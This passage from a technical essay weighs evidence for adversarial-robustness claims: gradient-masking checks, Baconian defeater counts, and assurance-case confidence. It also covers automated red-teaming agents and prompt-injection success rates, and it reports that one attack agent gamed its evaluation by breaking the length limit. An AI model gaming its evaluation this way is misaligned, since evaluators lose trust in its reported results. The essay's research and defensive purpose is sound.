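| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred to the real model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
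| Best combination of tailored attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

In the third row, an attack on an altered copy of the model did better than an attack on the model itself, which is a familiar symptom of gradient masking. An evaluator who ran only AutoAttack would not have seen this.

Two existing tests would also have revealed the problem. The first plots the loss over a two-dimensional slice of image space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial input. For this defense, the plot was full of spikes and local optima, and most of the spikes disappeared when the evaluators switched off the randomness. Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed the second, a unit test for attacks. The evaluator replaces the model's final layer, trains the new one so that every test image is sure to have an adversarial input nearby, and runs the original attack on the modified model. For this defense, the attack found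 an adversarial input only 60% of the time, even though one always existed.

The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the change to the image from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the error. The corrected version saves the altered images and checks them with a separate script. Such a check is worth looking for when counting broken defenses.

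*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly describes a persistent cycle of new defenses and successful attacks, and finds no defense satisfactory for deployed systems that process both images and text.

### Papers that declared masking absent

The checks have failed to detect gradient masking at least once. Parametric Noise Injection passed a check for five symptoms, but Popovic and colleagues later showed that it masks gradients. Other papers have also used the checks as proof that a defense does not mask its gradients.

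In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) added a second network meant to correct the labels an attack has changed. They ran five checks on CIFAR-10.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| One-step PGD against 40-step PGD | 76.81% and 44.83% accuracy |
| Transferred PGD against white-box PGD | 70.13% and 44.83% accuracy |
| PGD with an effectively unlimited budget | 0% accuracy |
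| 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had not broken | No adversarial inputs |
| PGD at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% accuracy |

They concluded that the defense does not use gradient masking. These results rule out some serious faults, such as a zero gradient, but several of the checks were easy to pass. A transfer attack was unlikely to reduce accuracy below 44.83%, and random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples in thousands of dimensions. If the one-step attack used the same step size as the 40-step attack, 0.007, its step covered less than a quarter of the perturbation budget, whereas the usual one-step attack uses all of it.

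Zhou and colleagues' main results contain a warning sign that the five checks don't cover. Two attacks, CW and DDN, limit the overall length of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and the paper lists both with a budget of 0.5. The new defense kept 43.17% accuracy against CW but only 10.63% against DDN. If both attacks used the same images, CW missed adversarial inputs for at least 32% of them. Both attacks reduced an ordinary adversarially trained network to almost 0% accuracy, so something about the new defense hindered CW, possibly masking. The advantage against CW nearly disappeared when Zhou and colleagues combined their defense with two other forms of adversarial training, and they left the reason for future work.

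None of this shows that the PGD figure is far too high. Under AutoAttack, the defended network kept 39.43% accuracy, only 0.42 points more than the ordinary adversarially trained network and well within the variation between runs. Under FWA, an attack the paper lists with the same per-pixel budget, it kept 29.53%. But the ordinary network kept only 15% under FWA, compared with 39% under AutoAttack, so FWA may have made changes that the other attacks could not. If FWA stayed within the budget, 29.53% is the better upper bound on robust accuracy. A reader could reasonably accept that the defense has some robustness, mostly from adversarial training, without accepting that masking is absent.

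In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) reached the same verdict from three checks. Their method trains a network on images altered to resemble the style and content of another class. It kept 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, compared with 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Such a large improvement calls for strong evidence, but they applied one check too loosely. Passing it requires accuracy to reach zero at a large enough budget, and they counted a decrease as a pass. They noted that the decrease followed a similar trend to that of Feature Scatter, a defense that Gomes later found suspect.

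The reported results also suggest the attacks had not converged. Accuracy under a CW attack fell from 74.9% at 20 steps to 73.2% at 40 and 71.8% at 100. A longer run or a different loss might have lowered it further.

### CLEVER, a score that needs no attack

If attacks can fail silently, one alternative is to estimate robustness without running any. CLEVER, a score Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates how far an attacker would have to move an image before its label could change. If m is the gap between the model's two highest class scores, and K is the fastest rate at which that gap can change with distance near the image, then no change shorter than m/K can alter the label. The true value of K is usually unknown, so CLEVER estimates it from the largest gradients measured at random points nearby.

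Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple counterexample. Take an undefended network g, put a staircase function in front of it, and call the combined model f:

$$f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c}$$

With c = 255, h rounds each pixel value to a level that ordinary digital images already use, so the network works almost exactly as before and is just as easy to attack. But the gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER estimates K as zero and the supposedly safe distance m/K becomes infinite.

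CLEVER is only meant for functions whose rate of change is bounded, so one objection is that it doesn't apply to a staircase, which jumps. Goodfellow answers this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the condition. The ramps must be very narrow for a random full image to be likely to miss them all. If they took up a fifth of each step, a random CIFAR-10 image would almost certainly have at least one of its 3,072 values on a ramp, and CLEVER would measure a large gradient.

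Rounding in computer arithmetic can have the same effect even when the design has no staircase, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, so a high score does not guarantee robustness. The invented classifier's quantiser is also a staircase, so CLEVER would rate the classifier as extremely robust, although a white-box attack succeeds on 47% of the test images (invented).

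### Data that would measure the miss rate

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of their indicators fires, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a set of models in which they had confirmed masking without relying on the symptoms.

Researchers could test the checks on a set of models whose masking status is known. They would start with networks that have known adversarial inputs, add components that hide the gradients, and mix in some adversarially trained networks that don't mask. Evaluators who didn't know which models were masked would then run the checks. The share of masked models that passed would be the miss rate for that set, and the share of unmasked models that failed would be the false alarm rate. The 12 masked configurations used to set *Auto-ART*'s threshold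 can't also provide an independent test of it. Any set built this way would also mostly contain the kinds of masking that researchers already know about.

A follow-up study of real defenses would avoid that problem. Researchers would run the same checks on every defense published in a given year and record the results before attacking any of them. They would then have to attack every defense equally hard, including those that passed the checks, or the study would repeat the selection problem in the 2018 evidence. For each defense they broke, they would also need to record whether the original attack had failed because of masking or because it had the wrong objective.

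The thirteen defenses from 2020 come closest to such a study. Two of them (15%) had no clear warning sign, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 45%. The 15% isn't a miss rate for masking, because attacks with better objectives broke both defenses and many of the other evaluations had left out the relevant checks. To show with 95% confidence that the checks miss fewer than 5% of masked models, researchers would need to test at least 59 masked models without a miss.

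## What does a count of eliminated defeaters say about confidence?

The developers of the invented classifier have eliminated six of their seven defeaters, so their score is 6|7. The remaining defeater, D7, is the doubt about attacks missing from the list. Users of the i|n score call it a Baconian probability, but neither of its two established meanings is the probability that a claim is true, so 6|7 does not mean that the claim is about 86% likely to be true.

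### Cohen's ranks

Baconian probability is named after Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that support for a general rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, not with the number of favourable observations. Graydon's NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) explains how the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this idea into a system of grades.

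Cohen's example is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. They might have been using its shape or smell instead of its colour, so he varied those too. In Cohen's system, each field of research has a list of such variables, each known to falsify at least one generalisation in the field. Researchers put the variables most likely to falsify a hypothesis first. Test t<sub>1</sub> varies the first variable, t<sub>2</sub> varies the first two together, and so on up to t<sub>n</sub>, which varies them all. A hypothesis has the grade i|n if t<sub>i</sub> is the last test it passes.

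Because each test includes the earlier ones, a hypothesis that passes t<sub>4</sub> must also pass t<sub>3</sub>, and the evidence supports it better than a rival that fails t<sub>4</sub>. But the grades give only an order. The step from 3|n to 4|n may add far more support than the step from 1|n to 2|n, and intermediate grades from different fields can't be compared. Cohen considered counting passed trials instead but rejected the idea, partly because some variables matter much more than others. For a hypothesis about birds' plumage, he suggested, whether the bird is mating may matter more than the temperature.

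Repeating a test can't raise the grade. Cohen applied the same rule to statistical claims, where a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but only a new kind of circumstance raises the grade. If the developers ran the same attacks on a million images instead of 10,000, the interval around their 51% would shrink from about one percentage point either side to a tenth of a point, but the grade would stay the same.

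### A count of leaf defeaters

Goodenough and colleagues use i|n differently, to count how many of an argument's leaf defeaters have been eliminated. Their keypad argument scores 4|6, and both remaining defeaters concern the step from clean logs to unambiguous markings. That step has three defeaters, so it scores 1|3.

They write that the denominator is "not so interesting" and that they care mainly about the remaining doubts. Those doubts are the reasons confidence is less than total, and engineers can decide whether each one deserves more work.

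A count of eliminated defeaters shows how much the developers have checked, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues describe a program with four blocks of code, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error that would show up whenever the block runs. Because such errors are rare, the probability that the program has none is already 0.999<sup>4</sup>, or 99.6%, before any testing. A successful test that runs three of the blocks raises the probability to 99.9% and the count from 0|4 to 3|4.

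### Graydon's objection and the best reply

Graydon points out that this count drops the conditions that made Cohen's comparisons valid. Nobody has to rank the defeaters by importance, and eliminating one doesn't imply that the earlier ones have been eliminated. He imagines a claim about software that relies on a test report. One defeater is that the engineers tested the wrong version. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was writing it, which is possible but absurdly unlikely. Eliminating either defeater adds the same amount to the count, so one argument can have a higher count than another but weaker support.

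Ranks also do not support arithmetic, and Graydon recommends renaming the count so that people don't confuse it with Cohen's grades. He says researchers would need to identify a benefit of the count, show that using it brings that benefit, and show that the benefit outweighs the harm done when a higher score misleads someone. He knew of no published study that had done the last two. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the amount of confidence gained from each removed defeater is still undefined. The name "Baconian probability" is still in use, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) lists Baconian probabilities among the quantitative methods for estimating confidence.

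Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to convert the count into a beta distribution, which spreads belief over the values between 0 and 1. The number of removed doubts sets one parameter and the number of remaining doubts sets the other. Duan and colleagues say that 8|10 represents higher confidence than 4|5, even though it leaves two doubts open instead of one.

Goodenough and his co-authors reply that sensible developers would not pad a list with trivial defeaters, just as they would not list extremely unlikely hazards. This relies on good faith, and Gohar and colleagues warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and about measures that people manipulate to look rigorous. Honest analysts can also arrive at different counts. In Goodenough and colleagues' own example, the test covers one of the four-block program's two possible paths, so an argument about paths scores 1|2 while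 an argument about blocks scores 3|4. They conclude that scores from different arguments cannot be compared.

A better reply is to claim less for the count. Suppose two cases use the same list of defeaters, and one has eliminated every defeater the other has, plus at least one more. If the evidence is equally good in both, the case that has eliminated more is at least as well supported, however much the defeaters differ in importance. Graydon suggests a similar rule for comparing chains of reasoning, in which one chain must do at least as well as the other at every step. The rule for defeaters can't compare a case that has eliminated D1 to D3 with one that has eliminated D4 to D6, although both score 3|7. But it does make the count a reasonable way to track progress through a fixed list.

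### Splitting a defeater

The list of defeaters for the invented classifier isn't fixed, because the developers choose how finely to divide their doubts. D6 covers all query-based attacks. Suppose the developers had run a decision-based attack alongside the score-based one, and that it left 61% accuracy and broke no image that the other attacks had spared. They could then replace D6 with two defeaters, one for each kind of query attack, and mark both as removed. Without any new evidence, the score would rise from 6|7 to 7|8, and the mean of Duan and colleagues' beta distribution would rise from 0.857 to 0.875.

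Goodenough and colleagues do have a rule for overlapping defeaters. Suppose the developers have removed i of m defeaters for one narrower claim, j of n for another, and k of p for the rest of the argument. Depending on how many defeaters the two narrower claims share, the combined score lies between

$$\frac{\max(i,j)+k}{\max(m,n)+p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{i+j+k}{m+n+p}$$

although neither expression is an ordinary fraction. For the two query attacks, i, j, m and n are all 1, while k is 5 and p is 6. The score is therefore 6|7 if the two defeaters are really the same and 7|8 if they are entirely separate. They are neither, because the two attacks work differently but noise hampers both. The rule has no setting for partial overlap.

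The number of open doubts is one under either score, which supports the advice to ignore the denominator. But that number also depends on how the developers divide the doubts, so a reviewer learns more from reading the open doubts than from counting them. If the developers split D7 into missing white-box attacks and missing black-box attacks, they have two open doubts and a score of 6|8, but no new reason to worry.

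### Ranking attacks by their record

Cohen's system would avoid this problem if evaluators could agree on a standard order of attacks. A rough order, by record of breaking defenses, might look like this:

| Place | Attack class | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White-box attack designed for the particular defense | Broke seven of nine defenses from 2018, one only partially, and all thirteen examined in 2020 |
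| 2 | AutoAttack | Breaks many models, but left DiffPure at 63.6% when PGD with EOT left 46.8% |
| 3 | Transfer attack | Even the best typically succeed less than half the time |
| 4 | Query attack | Does not need gradients, but noise often hampers it |
| 5 | Random sampling | Rarely finds anything among thousands of pixel values |

The lower rankings are partly guesswork because these results come from different defenses. The record also depends on which attacks researchers chose to run and which defenses they thought they could break.

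A bigger problem is that the attacks aren't nested. In Cohen's system, a hypothesis that passes a later test must also pass the earlier ones, but a classifier that withstands one attack may fail against another anywhere in the table. For the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense, a claim of 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have survived direct PGD but failed against PGD transferred from a simplified copy. The attackers' abilities are nested, though, because a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack.

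Evaluators can make the tests nested by adding attacks cumulatively and counting the images that survive all of them so far. For the invented classifier, suppose 5,300 images survive the white-box attack, 5,150 of those also survive the transfer attacks, and 5,100 of those also survive the query attacks. The claim requires 5,000, so the classifier passes all three tests, and passing the last one now guarantees passing the others. Starting the white-box search from the images that the transfer attack produced would be even closer to Cohen's method, because his tests vary several things together.

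Evaluators still can't use the resulting rank to compare two defenses. They have to redesign the white-box attack for each defense, so t<sub>1</sub> is a different test each time, and its difficulty depends on the evaluator's skill.

### What a clean result leaves open

Neither a rank nor a count takes account of how common gradient masking is. Bayes' rule does, but it needs figures that researchers mostly don't have. Suppose a new defense passes all the checks for masking, and assume that

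- seven in nine defenses of this kind mask their gradients, as in the 2018 sample
- the checks miss 10% of masked defenses (invented)
- the checks wrongly flag 5% of unmasked defenses (invented).

With M for masking, the probability that the defense masks its gradients anyway is

$$P(M\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\frac{7}{9}\times0.10}{\frac{7}{9}\times0.10+\frac{2}{9}\times0.95}\approx0.27$$

If only 30% of such defenses mask their gradients (also an invented figure), the probability falls to about 4%. The checks, their results and the number of defeaters removed are the same in both cases.

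The miss rate matters as much as the base rate, and the 2018 sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 35%.

| Share of defenses that mask | Chance of masking after a clean result, if the checks miss 10% | Chance of masking after a clean result, if the checks miss 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 9 | 27% | 56% |
| 30% | 4% | 14% |

False alarms matter much less here. Raising their rate from 5% to 20% changes the 27% to only 30%.

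People often ignore the base rate when they judge such results. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it, but people's average answer is 85%. Someone who knows that the checks miss 10% of masked defenses might make the same mistake and conclude that a defense that passes has a 10% chance of masking.

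The base rate of seven in nine may be out of date, and the calculation doesn't apply directly to the invented classifier, because its developers already know that the original gradients were useless. They need the chance that the gradients still mislead the attack after BPDA and EOT, which can't be calculated from the 2018 sample. That chance would also differ from the chance that the claim is false, since a model with masked gradients can still have 50% robust accuracy, and an attack with good gradients can fail because it has the wrong objective.

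### Measuring the evidence separately from the conclusion

A claim can be probable after a test simply because it was probable before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show how much the evidence itself contributes. The table applies four of them, including the one already used to weigh symptoms. The claim C is that a defense does not mask its gradients, and the evidence E is the clean result. The calculations use the 10% miss rate, the 5% false alarm rate, and base-10 logarithms.

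| Measure | Formula | If 7 in 9 defenses mask | If 30% mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | $\log\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(C)}$ | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Eells | $P(C\mid E)-P(C)$ | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Good | $\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\neg C)}$ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | $\frac{a-b}{a+b}$, where a is the probability of E if C is true and b is its probability if C is false | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The last two measures depend only on the checks' error rates, so they don't change with the base rate. The first two are smaller when masking is rare, because the claim was already probable and a clean result could raise its probability less. Good's measure is useful for deciding whether the checks are worth running. But a score of 0.98, which means a clean result is 9.5 times as likely without masking as with it, can still leave a 27% chance of masking.

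In Assurance 2.0, evaluators use these measures to decide whether a piece of evidence is strong enough to accept. They then use the ordinary probability P(C|E) to estimate confidence in the case.

### Attacks that fail together

The same reasoning shows why two similar attacks shouldn't count as two separate eliminations. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E<sub>2</sub>, adds to the first:

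$$\frac{P(C\mid E_2\wedge E_1)}{P(C\mid E_1)}=\frac{P(E_2\mid C\wedge E_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1)}$$

Let C now be the claim of 50% robust accuracy. E<sub>1</sub> is the result that the score-based attack leaves accuracy at 50% or higher, and E<sub>2</sub> is the same result for the decision-based attack. If the claim is true, neither attack can push accuracy below 50%, except through scoring noise. The numerator on the right is therefore about 1, so the gain depends on the denominator, which is how predictable the second attack's failure was after the first attack failed.

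Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the score-based attack fails to refute a false claim 70% of the time (both figures are invented). If that attack fails, the chance rises to 59%. If the decision-based attack also fails to refute a false claim 70% of the time, regardless of the first result, its failure raises the chance to 67%. But both attacks query the same noisy classifier, so the second may be more likely to fail when the first has failed. If the decision-based attack then fails to refute a false claim 95% of the time (also invented), the chance rises only to 60%. The second failure adds about one percentage point instead of eight, although the count of eliminated defeaters rises by one in either case.

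Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that further evidence should be diverse. After a set of successful tests, another success is no surprise, so they suggest a different kind of evidence, such as analysing the code without running it. For the classifier, an adaptive attack from an independent team would probably add more than another query attack.

The other eliminations also share causes. The evidence against D1, D2 and D3 comes from the same white-box attack, and every attack result depends on the check on D4. The developers could record a shared cause as a separate defeater, such as "Unless the noise hampers every query attack". They would then have to answer it once, with evidence that bears on both attacks, instead of eliminating two versions of the same doubt.

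A second attack can reduce confidence in a claim even when it fails to refute it. Goodenough and colleagues cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that two lines of argument can justify less confidence than one, for example when the second casts doubt on part of the first. The invented classifier's first transfer attack did this by discrediting the original PGD result without refuting the claim.

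### Assurance 2.0's overall probability

Assurance 2.0 can also produce a probability for the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby first check that the argument is logically sound, and only then combine the probabilities attached to its evidence and assumptions. They suggest two ways to do this. With p<sub>i</sub> for confidence in item i,

$$P_{\text{product}}=\prod_i p_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{sum of doubts}}=1-\sum_i(1-p_i)$$

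Suppose, as an invented example, that the developers are 95% confident in each of their six eliminations. Multiplying these confidences gives an overall probability of 74%, while adding the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives 70%. If they split D6 and assign 95% to each half, the results fall to 70% and 65%. The split raises the count but lowers the probability, although the evidence is the same. The developers can avoid this by keeping their combined confidence in the two halves at the original 95%, but the formulas don't require this.

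Correlation is a problem here too, because the product assumes the items are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound on confidence even if they aren't. Bloomfield and Rushby expect reasonable estimates to lie between the two, but that range is too narrow if the eliminations tend to fail together. In the extreme case where one shared flaw is the only thing that could invalidate any of them, the chance that all six are sound is 95%.

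Neither figure includes D7. On a strict reading, a claim with an open defeater gets zero confidence, and so does everything that depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby's software lets people set a different value by hand, so the final probability would depend heavily on their opinion of D7.

The formulas can also give implausibly low results for large cases. If a claim depends on four items that each have 99% confidence, the product is 96%. With four layers of such steps, confidence in the top claim falls to about 7%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute numbers may have little value, and they mainly use them to find weak parts of an argument and compare alternatives. They also report that Graydon and Holloway tested twelve earlier methods by altering the original authors' examples, and that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect this happened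 because those methods combined the assessment of logic and probability, but they had not yet tried their own method on the same examples.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts Assurance 2.0 for advanced AI systems on similar terms. According to the paper, the comparisons should be useful even if the method can't give an absolute probability, but it leaves open whether the numbers are worth the effort of producing them.

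### Grades in words

Diemert and colleagues grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high instead of calculating it. Whoever writes the assurance case also writes inference rules that assign a grade to each combination of evidence, and justifies each rule. In one example, the defeater is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't, because neither can prove that defects are absent. Adding a formal proof raises the grade. Diemert and colleagues prefer words to numbers because these judgments usually depend on experience, technical standards and project details.

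For D6, the developers might write these rules:

- If only query attacks that the noise hampers have failed, there is low confidence that D6 is resolved.
- If a query attack that averages out the noise has also converged and failed, there is moderate confidence.
- If a proof covers every change within the budget, there is high confidence.

The score-based and decision-based attacks both fall under the first rule, so splitting D6 gives two low grades instead of one. The same approach might give all six eliminations the following grades, which are invented.

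| Defeater | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D1, useless gradients | High | Two different stand-ins for the rounding give the same result |
| D2, too few noise draws | Moderate | Extra draws change nothing, but averaging can fail if draws have different weaknesses |
| D3, a poor optimum | Low | Weaker attacks broke 200 images that this one missed |
| D4, the wrong model | High | The files match and both copies give the same outputs |
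| D5, a transfer attack | Low | Transfer attacks often leave more than 50% even when a claim is false |
| D6, a query attack | Low | Noise hampers every query attack that the developers ran |

A reviewer learns much more from this than from 6|7. It also comes closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 request that confidence reflect the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

Verbal grades are still ranks, so two high grades and three low ones don't average out to moderate. The author has to write a rule for combining them. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this with an assurance case for air traffic control software that should detect when two aircraft use the same identifying code. Nobody had analysed how many hazardous situations the simulations covered, so the rules gave low confidence in that coverage. This ruled out high confidence that the software would detect duplicate codes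 in time.

They don't settle how much residual doubt a rule can tolerate before its grade should fall, though they think requiring none would be impractical. They also don't test whether different engineers would give the same grades. *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence, uses fuzzy sets to express degrees of confidence in claims and defeaters. It also uses twelve published requirements to check that the author's rules for combining these degrees handle defeaters consistently.

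If the developers let the lowest grade decide the result, they would report low confidence that none of the attacks on their list refutes the claim. Another query attack of the same kind would not change that. To raise the grade, they would need better evidence against D3, D5 and D6.

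## Can the doubt about unlisted attacks be removed?

In the invented example, the developers have marked D1 to D6 as removed, and the classifier still labels 5,100 of the 10,000 test images correctly under every attack they ran. They infer the claim of 50% robust accuracy from these results using the rule "If all listed defeaters are removed, the claim holds". D7, "Unless an attack class missing from this list succeeds", undercuts that rule. This is the completeness doubt, which arises in any argument that works through a list.

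Running the listed attacks for longer cannot remove the doubt about unlisted ones. More steps, restarts or queries bring the measured accuracy closer to the lowest figure that the listed attacks can reach, but they don't show how far that figure is above the true robust accuracy. If a new attack is added to the list and fails, the developers can rule out one more rebutting defeater, but D7 still applies to any attack missing from the longer list. The failure is still some evidence against D7, especially if the new attack works differently from the others.

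The developers must rule out every permitted attack, because a critic needs only one that breaks another 101 images. In use, an attacker may want to break just one image and can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The attempts evidently tended to fail together, so a hundred similar failures are weaker evidence of safety than a hundred independent ones would be.

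### Arguing from the search

Safety engineers have the same problem, because they can't prove that a list of hazards is complete. Instead they argue that they used a systematic method, included people with the right expertise, had outsiders review the list and kept looking until they stopped finding new hazards. The developers could argue in the same way from who attacked the classifier, how independently the attackers worked and how long they went without finding anything new. The case for doing so is strong, because D7 is a doubt about the search for attacks and this evidence bears on it directly.

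Independence is partly measurable. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample, marking it, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second sample. The same method can estimate how many images are breakable. The white-box attack broke 4,700 images and the best transfer attack broke 4,500. Suppose 4,350 of these were the same images (all invented). The estimated total is

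$$\frac{4{,}700\times4{,}500}{4{,}350}\approx4{,}862$$

which would leave the claim true with 138 images to spare. But the two attacks had already broken 4,850 images between them, and the query attacks then broke another 50, taking the total to 4,900. The estimate was too low because it assumes that the two samples are independent, while some images are easy for every attack. An image that every listed attack finds hard, and that an unlisted attack would break easily, contributes nothing to the calculation.

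A process argument can also include a test of the searchers. The developers could give an outside team copies of the classifier with planted weaknesses and count how many the team finds. If the team misses half of them, its report of finding nothing in the real classifier deserves little trust. Even if it finds them all, the test shows only that the team can find the kinds of weakness the developers thought to plant.

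The analogy with hazards also has a weak point, because attackers invent new methods in response to new defenses, while the physical hazards of a chemical plant don't change when someone lists them. *Auto-ART* recounts that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models, measured accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten points. A thorough search the year before would have missed those attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against prompt injection, recalls that thirteen image defenses failed in 2020 despite adaptive evaluation. A process argument therefore has to show that the search was good, not just that it included adaptive attacks.

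### Agents that search for attacks

Outside experts are scarce, and automated search could make independent attempts much cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published image defenses on their own. It contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a training course. An agent succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images. The best agent broke 11 of the 51 real implementations. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the language model.

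The rates rose within months. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and that several agents together broke 37%. The same group of agents broke 87% of the course exercises, which suggests that messy research code is a large part of the difficulty. In the first version, the best agent got only 31 of the 51 implementations running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of one software library. The agent was weakest against misleading gradients, the fault that matters most here, and never found a fix for them.

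These rates allow a rough estimate of what a failed search is worth. If a share b of defenses can be broken and an agent breaks a share s, the probability that a defense can be broken after the agent has failed is

$$\frac{b-s}{1-s}$$

With b = 80% (invented), the results are as follows.

| Share of defenses the agent breaks | Chance that a defense is breakable after the agent fails |
|---|---|
| 21% (best single agent in the first version) | 75% |
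| 37% (several agents together) | 68% |
| 70% (invented) | 33% |

A failed search by the 2025 agents would hardly change anyone's mind. The calculation also counts every success as real, but Carlini and colleagues warn that their copies of some defenses may be simplified and that a success is not a definitive break. However, their threshold for success is too demanding for a claim like the invented one. If the classifier scored 90% on unaltered images (invented), an agent that reduced its accuracy to 46% would refute the claim of 50% but still count as a failure.

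The image-defense rates are from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. More recent work mostly concerns language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms and tested them in a loop. Against an open model that screens messages for harmful content, the best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen requests, compared with 48% for the best of 33 existing methods. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applied automated search to commercial coding agents and reported a mean success rate of 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search. Part of that gap may come from a stronger language model, since the rival searches used a different one.

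*Claudini* recommends that any new defense should at least withstand this kind of search. That seems a reasonable minimum, but it leaves much of D7 unresolved. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and the paper reports no fundamentally new algorithm. Agents that started with a single known attack did far worse than those given the full library. The two best agents, built on models from different companies, independently arrived at the same idea. Ten agents may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent searches, and they are likely to search most thoroughly near attacks the developers have already listed. Human attackers still add something, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that they often do better than automated methods when defenses are dynamic.

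Someone also has to check the agents' work. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation, for example by exceeding the fixed length limit. An agent attacking the invented classifier might report a success that exceeds the 8/255 budget, so a separate script should measure the change to every image.

Cheap search strengthens a process argument when the developers make it, because they can afford more attempts, and each failed attempt is stronger evidence if the agent usually succeeds. But it also makes the result go out of date faster, since a search that was thorough by 2025 standards looks weak once a newer agent can break twice as many defenses for a few dollars. Newer agents don't change whether the invented claim is true, because it concerns the worst image within the budget, whether or not anyone has found it. If the claim is false, better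 agents will expose it sooner, which is bad for the developers but good for anyone relying on the classifier.

### Language models that propose defeaters

A language model can also look for gaps in the list without attacking anything. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one at a time, and asked for all the defeaters of each. One case covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other covers a drone's battery. Analysts had written 123 defeaters for the two cases. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%. It had no examples and no information about either system beyond the claims.

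*CoDefeater* reports that the model generally struggled with defeaters that question an implicit assumption. For example, one collider claim relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false reading, but the model took the choice of signal for granted. Robustness evaluations have also failed because of an unquestioned assumption, as when an attack maximised a loss that did not match the attacker's goal.

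The study used the analysts' list as the answer key, so it measures how well the model reproduces defeaters that people had already thought of. This means the 14% is also not the share of all defeaters that the model would miss. D7 is about defeaters that people had not thought of, and the model's new proposals are better evidence on that. It proposed five feasible new defeaters for the drone, such as repeatedly having to dodge interference like bird attacks, along with some far-fetched ones about budget constraints. The five feasible additions show that the analysts' list was incomplete, but not how many defeaters are still missing.

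Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues (2024) ran a narrower test in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*. They asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, and two experts graded the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average grade was 1.40, so the model could answer questions about the notation, but this does not show that it could find the defeaters in a real case. Both studies used models that are now old. A current model would probably produce a better list, and the developers should ask one because it costs almost nothing, but they would still have no measure of what the list left out.

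### Narrowing the claim

The developers could instead claim only that at least 50% of the test images survive the listed attacks at the recorded settings. Their evidence fully supports this claim, which is also easy to check. D7 is then irrelevant, because the claim does not cover unlisted attacks. However, users of the classifier cannot restrict attackers to the list, so they must deal with the doubt about unlisted attacks themselves, usually knowing less about attacks than the developers do.

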